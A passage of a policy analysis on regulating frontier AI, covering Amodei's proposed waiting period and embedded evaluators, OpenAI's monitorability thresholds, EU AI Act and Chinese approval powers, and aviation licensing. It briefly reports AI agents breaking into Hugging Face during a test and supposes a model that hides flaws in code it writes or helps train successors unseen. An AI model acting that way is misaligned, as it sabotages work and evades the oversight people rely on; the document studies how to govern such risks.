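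He thought calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He thought they could learn much more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

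Altman also said that month that companies' earlier safety frameworks had dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases" before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

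By 30 November Amodei wanted legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, gives a detailed summary:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
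2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties with a licence, would test models for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. Regulators could block any release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit. A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
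5. Capability thresholds. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him.

The second principle goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which concentrated on models in deployment. It is also far from the company's October draft bill, which required an imminent risk of catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called that draft "pretty reasonable". After reading the November essay, he complained that the draft "did not try to do" any of the sensible things in the essay, Common Dreams reported. He said he would change his mind about Anthropic if it put significant resources behind a strong federal bill based on the five principles.

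Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with that law to protect a company from lawsuits.

### How the waiting period would work

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks is beyond today's AI but may be possible soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep self-improvement from getting out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

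In an invented example, Larch finishes training Heron on 1 March and immediately starts work on a successor, Kestrel, to be followed by Osprey. Using only its older models, Larch takes 180 days to develop each new one. Using Heron would double that speed, and using Kestrel would quadruple it. During a new model's waiting period, Larch can keep using models whose waiting periods have ended.

| Waiting period | Larch finishes Kestrel | Larch finishes Osprey |
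|---|---|---|
| None | 30 May | 14 July |
| 14 days | 6 June | 28 July |
| 60 days | 29 June | 12 September |
| 90 days | 14 July | 12 October |

With a 90-day wait, Larch does the first half of the work on Kestrel at the old speed. Heron joins on 30 May, and the second half takes 45 days. The wait delays Kestrel by only 45 days because Larch keeps working throughout. Kestrel must then wait too. Larch develops Osprey with Heron's help and finishes it in 90 days, on the day Kestrel's wait ends, so Kestrel contributes nothing to Osprey.

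Besides the delay itself, the rule's main benefit is that Larch builds only with models that people have had at least 90 days to examine. Suppose evaluators discover in April that Heron sometimes hides flaws in the code it writes. Under the rule, none of Heron's code has gone into Kestrel yet. Without the rule, Heron would have been working on Kestrel for weeks, and Larch would have to search all the code Heron had written.

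A fixed waiting period does not stop the acceleration, though. Larch can use Kestrel's help from 12 October, and its next model then takes 45 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that a waiting period alone would not stop this, unless the agency kept extending it as models improved. The capability thresholds could do more, but only if the agency set them low enough to hold a model back.

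The example probably exaggerates how much one new model speeds up research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. But several models contributed to that doubling, whereas Heron achieves it alone in the example.

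The words "much more capable" could also let companies avoid the wait. If the law applied to models at least 20 per cent more capable than their predecessors, on some agreed scale, Larch could train five models in a row, each 15 per cent more capable than the one before. The last would be twice as capable as the model Larch started with, and Larch would never have had to wait. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that had completed a wait.

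### Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed model

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks as Dario Amodei* reports that safety and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

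Anthropic's rule covers more models than the proposed law would, because any advance in the frontier counts. But in the example it delays Osprey by only two weeks, which is very little time to find out whether a model is hiding something. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported that Amodei said even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting on the next generation, and that Anthropic might lengthen it. A company that waits 90 days by itself also falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all equally.

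The company also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to better protect its models' weights from theft, one of the dangers Toner has in mind.

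Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay shows that a leading company can postpone a major training run without an emergency. However, Parekh notes that Amodei described all these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could end them at any time.

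### What an inspector would have to see

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a company that breaks the waiting period does so on its own computers, where outsiders can't see it. Suppose Larch secretly uses Heron to work on Kestrel in April. An inspector would first need the records of Heron's training run to know when the 90 days began. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so Larch could also have used a nearly finished copy in February. A rule that started the 90 days at the end of training would have to cover those copies too.

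The inspector would also need a log of everything staff and automated agents had asked Heron to do, and would have to match this large volume of material with changes to Larch's code. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and an inspector at such a company would have to know which model wrote each change.

Even a complete log of Heron's coding would not be enough, because Heron could also write practice problems for Kestrel or grade Kestrel's answers. The inspector would therefore have to trace where Kestrel's training data came from. Larch could also use Heron to train an older model that is allowed to work on Kestrel, and then use that model to transfer what it learned to Kestrel.

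The exemption for safety work would probably cause the most disputes. If an engineer asks Heron why a training run keeps failing, the answer may make Kestrel both safer and more capable. An inspector could not tell from logs which purpose the work served, and would have to understand the research and question the people doing it. The law would also have to specify how to treat work that serves both purposes. Under a strict rule, engineers would have to use older models for such work until the wait was over.

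Amodei expects embedded evaluators to be able to do this kind of checking. He wrote in September that they can verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" that a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives some idea of how this works. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text.

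The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. This would be a serious gap for an inspector enforcing a waiting period, because if Heron had thought of a better design for Kestrel, the design itself would be some of the best evidence.

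Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. That seems right, and METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. But METR can publish criticism of Anthropic without the company's consent, which an employee could hardly do.

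There may also be too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is fair for a general audit, but checking a waiting period is a narrower job. Software could do part of it by locking Heron out of the systems where Larch develops Kestrel and recording any attempt to get in.

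Mowshowitz doubts that the first principle, risk assessment, would achieve much by itself. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has two sets of rules, a compliance framework written for SB 53 and its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that any company would be careful about what it promises in a document the state can enforce. Either way, the document with legal force is the less informative one.

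An evaluator inside the company can compare a risk report with the records behind it, which makes the report harder to game. Readers outside the company may still be unable to check the result. Anthropic redacted a lot of METR's study of its research speed, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). (The study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.)

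A regulator could largely resolve this conflict. Bank examiners report to their agency in confidence, so a bank can show them things it would not publish. Inspectors of AI companies could also report in confidence, which would give Anthropic less reason to withhold its architecture. But the public would have to trust the agency's judgement instead of reading the evidence.

### OpenAI's memo

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a much shorter memo for OpenAI. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first is a limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. It would apply even to AI perfectly aligned with human intentions, because something far beyond our understanding might also be beyond our control. The second principle would require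 a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the memo follows a 22 November essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

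For measuring capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. When the probabilities vary from word to word, the calculation uses their geometric mean:

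perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that actually came next, and so on for n words.

Perplexity suits a rule about training quite well, because a developer can calculate it while a model is still in training. But two companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and count in the same units, and a model that saw the text in training will look better than it is. Perplexity may also miss abilities that a model gains later, when its developer trains it to carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws. The other evaluations would therefore matter a great deal, and the memo doesn't say what they should be.

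OpenAI and Anthropic agree on the central idea of the fifth principle, that a company should not pass a capability threshold without showing that its safeguards have kept up. Amodei also welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. OpenAI goes further in one respect by asking for a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Amodei doesn't ask for such a limit and proposes to control the pace of development. But the memo contains no waiting period, embedded evaluators or regulator. It calls for shared standards without saying who would write them or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

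OpenAI's account of September shows the weakness of that approach. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. A shared standard would help only if other companies followed it, and a company losing ground would be tempted not to. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Agreements between competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust problems. In September Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, while Altman thought companies could begin without new legislation or an antitrust exemption.

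### Thresholds without numbers

Neither plan gives a value for any threshold, so Larch could not work out today whether either would allow it to train Kestrel. Amodei would leave the values to an agency such as CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. That is reasonable, since a number chosen in 2026 could soon be out of date and experts should choose it. But if the agency never set a threshold, because it was short of staff or the president preferred not to have one, the principle would have no effect. Congress could set a deadline and a provisional threshold that applied until the agency replaced it.

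Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more fundamental objection. They argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The scarcity of reliable tests supports their argument. An agency could respond by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that uncertainty about Kestrel's safety would count against training it. The threshold would then work as a licence, and the plan's strictness would depend almost entirely on what evidence the agency accepted.

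A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### A regulator inside development

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not explained how to control the officials with power over it.

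Officials would gain a lot of power. Customers and journalists notice when the government blocks a release, but if it stopped Larch from training Kestrel, perhaps nobody outside the company would know. Larch might not complain, because that would reveal its plans. Inspectors would also learn what each company was working on and how far it had got. Since leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a single 90-day extension could erase Larch's lead.

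Officials could also use a training block to bargain over what a model will and won't do. An agency that could block Anthropic from training the next Claude would have much more leverage over the company than the Pentagon had as a customer in their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Supporters can reply that withholding this power from officials is also dangerous, because an accident during training or internal use could be as serious as one after release. A mistaken training block also does less harm to the public than a mistaken recall, because no hospital or bank depends on Kestrel yet. Larch can save its progress and resume later, although it would lose money while its computers sat idle.

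Congress could extend the safeguards in Anthropic's June framework, such as court enforcement and the fixed list of violations, to training. It would have to rewrite the list, because the one violation that concerns danger refers to models "as deployed". Courts would usually have to close the hearings, since the evidence would be mostly trade secrets, but a judge could still ask why a rival's training run was going ahead.

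The waiting period is easier to protect from abuse than a power to block training. It would apply to every covered company automatically, so no official would have to decide whose model to hold back. Only extending it would require such a decision. Congress could require published reasons for any extension, limit each extension's length and let the company challenge it in court before the first 90 days ran out.

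## Blocking powers already in law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China can already keep a model off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, a company may release a model without permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can restrict or withdraw it. China requires most public AI services to pass a security assessment before they launch.

### Which models the EU rules cover

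The AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Anthropic's framework leaves out the last two.

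The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. A company can contest that by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also add an equally capable model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. *Article 51*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets out both routes. Neither depends on revenue, so the act can cover small companies that Anthropic's framework would exempt.

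The developer must tell the Commission about such a model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

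The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order access to models, require changes and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a question to a recall

Three articles of the EU's AI Act give the Commission a sequence of powers. Article 91 lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Article 93 lets it request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

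The European Commission's power to evaluate models is stronger than anything in the American bills. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, allows the Commission to demand source code, model weights and every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off its logs so that it can't watch what the testers are doing. METR, by contrast, still can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

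The Commission also chooses the outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the past 12 months. The company can object to an expert but can't pick one. These rules mostly prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

Article 93 sets a vague condition for a recall. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this makes a recall, the harshest measure, easier to justify than measures to reduce a risk. A court would probably correct this, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would have to explain why a milder step was not enough.

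The word "requests" is a little misleading, since a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for ignoring questions or refusing access, but the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3 per cent maximum to those as well.

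A fine still might not stop a determined company. One with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million, which could be less than it would lose by withdrawing its best model. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for breaking an order would reach a similar sum in about two months and keep growing.

### Blocking a model before it is released

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases by ordering interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence shows a breach at first sight. The Commission does not need a completed evaluation or a judge's approval.

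This is a full blocking power, and a broad one. The duty to reduce systemic risk is so general that a dangerous model will nearly always be grounds to suspect a breach, although in theory a company that had followed every rule could not be blocked for danger alone. The regulation also sets no maximum length for interim measures, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 45 days.

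The legal basis for interim measures is less secure than that for the other powers. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation meant to settle procedure. A blocked company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted. The Commission would probably cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the EU's Court of Justice let it order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. But that regulation allowed the Commission to order a company to end an infringement, whereas Article 93 only lets it make requests, so the court could rule either way.

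### Rights of defence and court review

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents, as long as they don't share it with their client. This arrangement is useful for evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak.

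The act applies a procedure from EU product-safety law to restrictions and recalls. The Commission must give its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The company can then sue in the General Court in Luxembourg. Suing does not suspend the measure, so the company must separately ask a judge to suspend it, and a full judgment can take years. The Commission might argue that a request can't be challenged, but the court would probably treat the request as a binding decision because refusal can lead to a fine.

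The EU's rules lack the safeguard of court enforcement that Anthropic proposed. But they are fairer about when a company can seek review. A company in the EU can go to court on the first day of an interim measure, while section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bars most review until the order is final.

### The people who would do the work

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out these tasks. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

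Forty specialists could probably examine one or two models thoroughly, but they would struggle to follow every release by every large developer. They also have to read incident reports and answer the companies' lawyers. The office can hire outside experts, but American evaluators are already scarce and Europe would be competing for many of the same people.

The AI Office isn't independent of politics either. It is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Recalling an American model would have diplomatic consequences, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

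### What the Commission had done by December 2026

No order against a model had become public by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a Commission spokesperson on 4 December saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. It had not fined anyone under these rules, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

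The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler represents AI providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

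According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. News reports often said, less precisely, that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

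On 11 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

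OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early November the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, and it received answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

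This is slow. Four months after the July attack on Hugging Face, officials were still finding out how many similar incidents there had been. Companies must report them, but the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that her staff had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

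The slowness is partly deliberate. The European Commission describes informal discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers only when these fail. This is reasonable for an incomplete document or a disputed risk assessment. No one knows whether the Commission would move faster if a model posed an immediate danger, because it has never tried. The requests do at least create a record that a company or a court can later examine, unlike the US Commerce Department's June order, which lacked one.

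### Whether testing is exempt

The outcome of the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the act's scope. The act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the act doesn't cover the incident.

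The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks arising from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be asking whether the company had properly considered what its model might do in a test, not regulating the test itself.

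The second reading is more persuasive for a model that the company already sells in Europe or will soon sell there, because a duty to consider the risks of development would mean very little if development never counted. It is harder to apply to an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, and a judge might well decide that the exemption was written for that case.

The European Commission's guidance treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service that it provides to others. The act could therefore apply if Larch used Heron to run part of its customer service in Europe, even if no customer had direct access. The exemption would probably apply if Larch used Heron only to research its successor, and the EU would then have no power over the activity that Amodei's waiting period is meant to control.

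### China's assessment and filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials interpret this criterion broadly enough to include practically any public chatbot.

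Despite its name, "filing" works much more like a licence than a notification. The company first assesses its own service and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the documents and test the service, then pass the case to the national office. The service can open to the public once the regulator accepts the filing.

A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes what the company has to test. (A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.) The 2024 document lists 31 risks and sets these minimum requirements, among others:

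- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those sampled.
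- Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

The third requirement prevents a company from passing by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so it has to give answers that officials accept.

The *Interim Measures* set no deadline for the review, and companies generally have to allow several months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, more than five months later, partly because the government was still writing the rules. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has risen since. The published totals don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or changed their models to pass.

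### Political content and catastrophic risk

The first group of risks in the 2024 document concerns "core socialist values". It includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism and damaging the country's image, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

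None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. A general passage in the document asks companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware or weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published under the regulator's guidance in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but it is voluntary.

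The pass marks also suit political content better than catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives one forbidden answer about a political leader, the company can apologise and correct it. A 5 per cent failure rate would be dangerous for a question about making a virus, because someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer, if each attempt were independent.

In China, a provider that finds illegal content after launch must stop the model from producing it, correct the fault and report it. The authorities can suspend a service in serious cases or if the provider refuses to make corrections.

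### Heron in both markets

Suppose that Larch finishes Heron on 1 March. A tester has got past its safeguards against biological weapons twice in 500 attempts.

In the EU, Larch has already told the Commission about Heron and assessed its risks, and it releases the model the same day. On 15 March the AI Office asks for the test results, which arrive on 5 April. Officials find them unconvincing and evaluate the model until 15 June. They conclude that attackers could easily avoid Larch's monitoring, and give the company ten working days to respond to a proposed restriction. At the beginning of July, after everyone in Europe has had access for four months, Larch limits Heron to vetted laboratories.

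That timetable is optimistic, since the Commission had published no evaluation in its real inquiries more than three months after the first requests. Officials could have used interim measures to stop Heron in February, but only if they had known about the bypass and had evidence of a breach.

In China, Larch would in practice need a local company to run the service. Suppose this company spends March testing Heron, files on 1 April and gets the regulator's acceptance on 1 August. Nobody in China could use the public service during those five months, and it would then open with the biological weakness unfixed. Even if the examiners had asked about viruses, Heron would have passed, because it refused 498 of the tester's 500 requests (99.6 per cent), well above the pass mark. The examiners would be much more likely to hold Heron back for what it wrote about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

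So the closed market causes the longer delay and, in this case, gives less protection. This shows that approval protects people only from the dangers officials test for. An approval system with a serious biological test could have caught the problem before anyone had access, so the case isn't an argument against licensing in general.

Neither system deals well with open weights. The Commission would have to block them before they were published. China's filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published Heron's weights on a foreign website would not obviously have to file.

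### Late launches in Europe

European regulators had blocked AI products before the AI Act gave them power over models. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. The authority acted far faster than the AI Office has so far, but its privacy grounds had little to do with catastrophic risk.

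Companies have also launched products late in the EU:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
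| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave little explanation |

Meta went further in July 2024 and said it would withhold its upcoming models that work with images as well as text, citing Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act.

European rules caused some of these delays, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't have directly caused any of them. OpenAI also held Sora back from the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent law. Companies may have been cautious because they expected the act, which would be hard to detect from outside. They also have an interest in blaming regulation for a delay they might have wanted anyway, for instance to add languages or computing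 capacity.

There is much less evidence about the period since the duties began. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Most people in Europe and the United States couldn't use Mythos Preview in the spring, though Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fable 5 disappeared from Europe in June because of a US government order.

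Other EU laws also affect AI products, so the AI Act's effect is hard to isolate. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company deciding whether to launch in Europe has to consider all of these laws together, and repealing the AI Act's recall power would leave in place the privacy and competition rules that caused the best-documented delays.

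## How aircraft and drugs are licensed

In his June essay, Amodei named cars, aircraft and drugs as the best comparisons for frontier AI, because the economy needs them and a bad design can kill many people. Of the three, only aircraft and drugs need US government approval before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order recalls afterwards.

Later in the same essay, Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he worries that AI will soon discover more drugs than officials can handle. For drugs, he is more concerned about slow regulators than about dangers they might miss. His two positions are consistent if frontier models are more dangerous than the medicines they help discover, but he is still proposing for his own industry a kind of system whose delays he wants to cut elsewhere. He also thinks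 that comparing AI to aircraft may soon understate the danger, and that the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The FAA approves each new aircraft design through a process called type certification:

1. The manufacturer discusses its design with the FAA and applies.
2. The two sides settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
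3. They agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground test or test flight.
4. The manufacturer builds prototypes and carries out the tests, and the FAA checks the results.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each aircraft it builds.

A completely new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years to certify. Once it is in service, the FAA continues to monitor the design and can order repairs or ground the fleet.

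*Certified Safe* proposes applying this sequence to AI. A developer would need permission to start training a model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements and on an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating who could use it and with what safeguards. Permission would be required before training because a trained model, unlike a prototype aircraft, is already the finished product, and a thief could copy it before anyone had tested it.

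*Certified Safe* justifies using the FAA as a model by citing its record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, although the cause was not a faulty aircraft design.

### One in a billion

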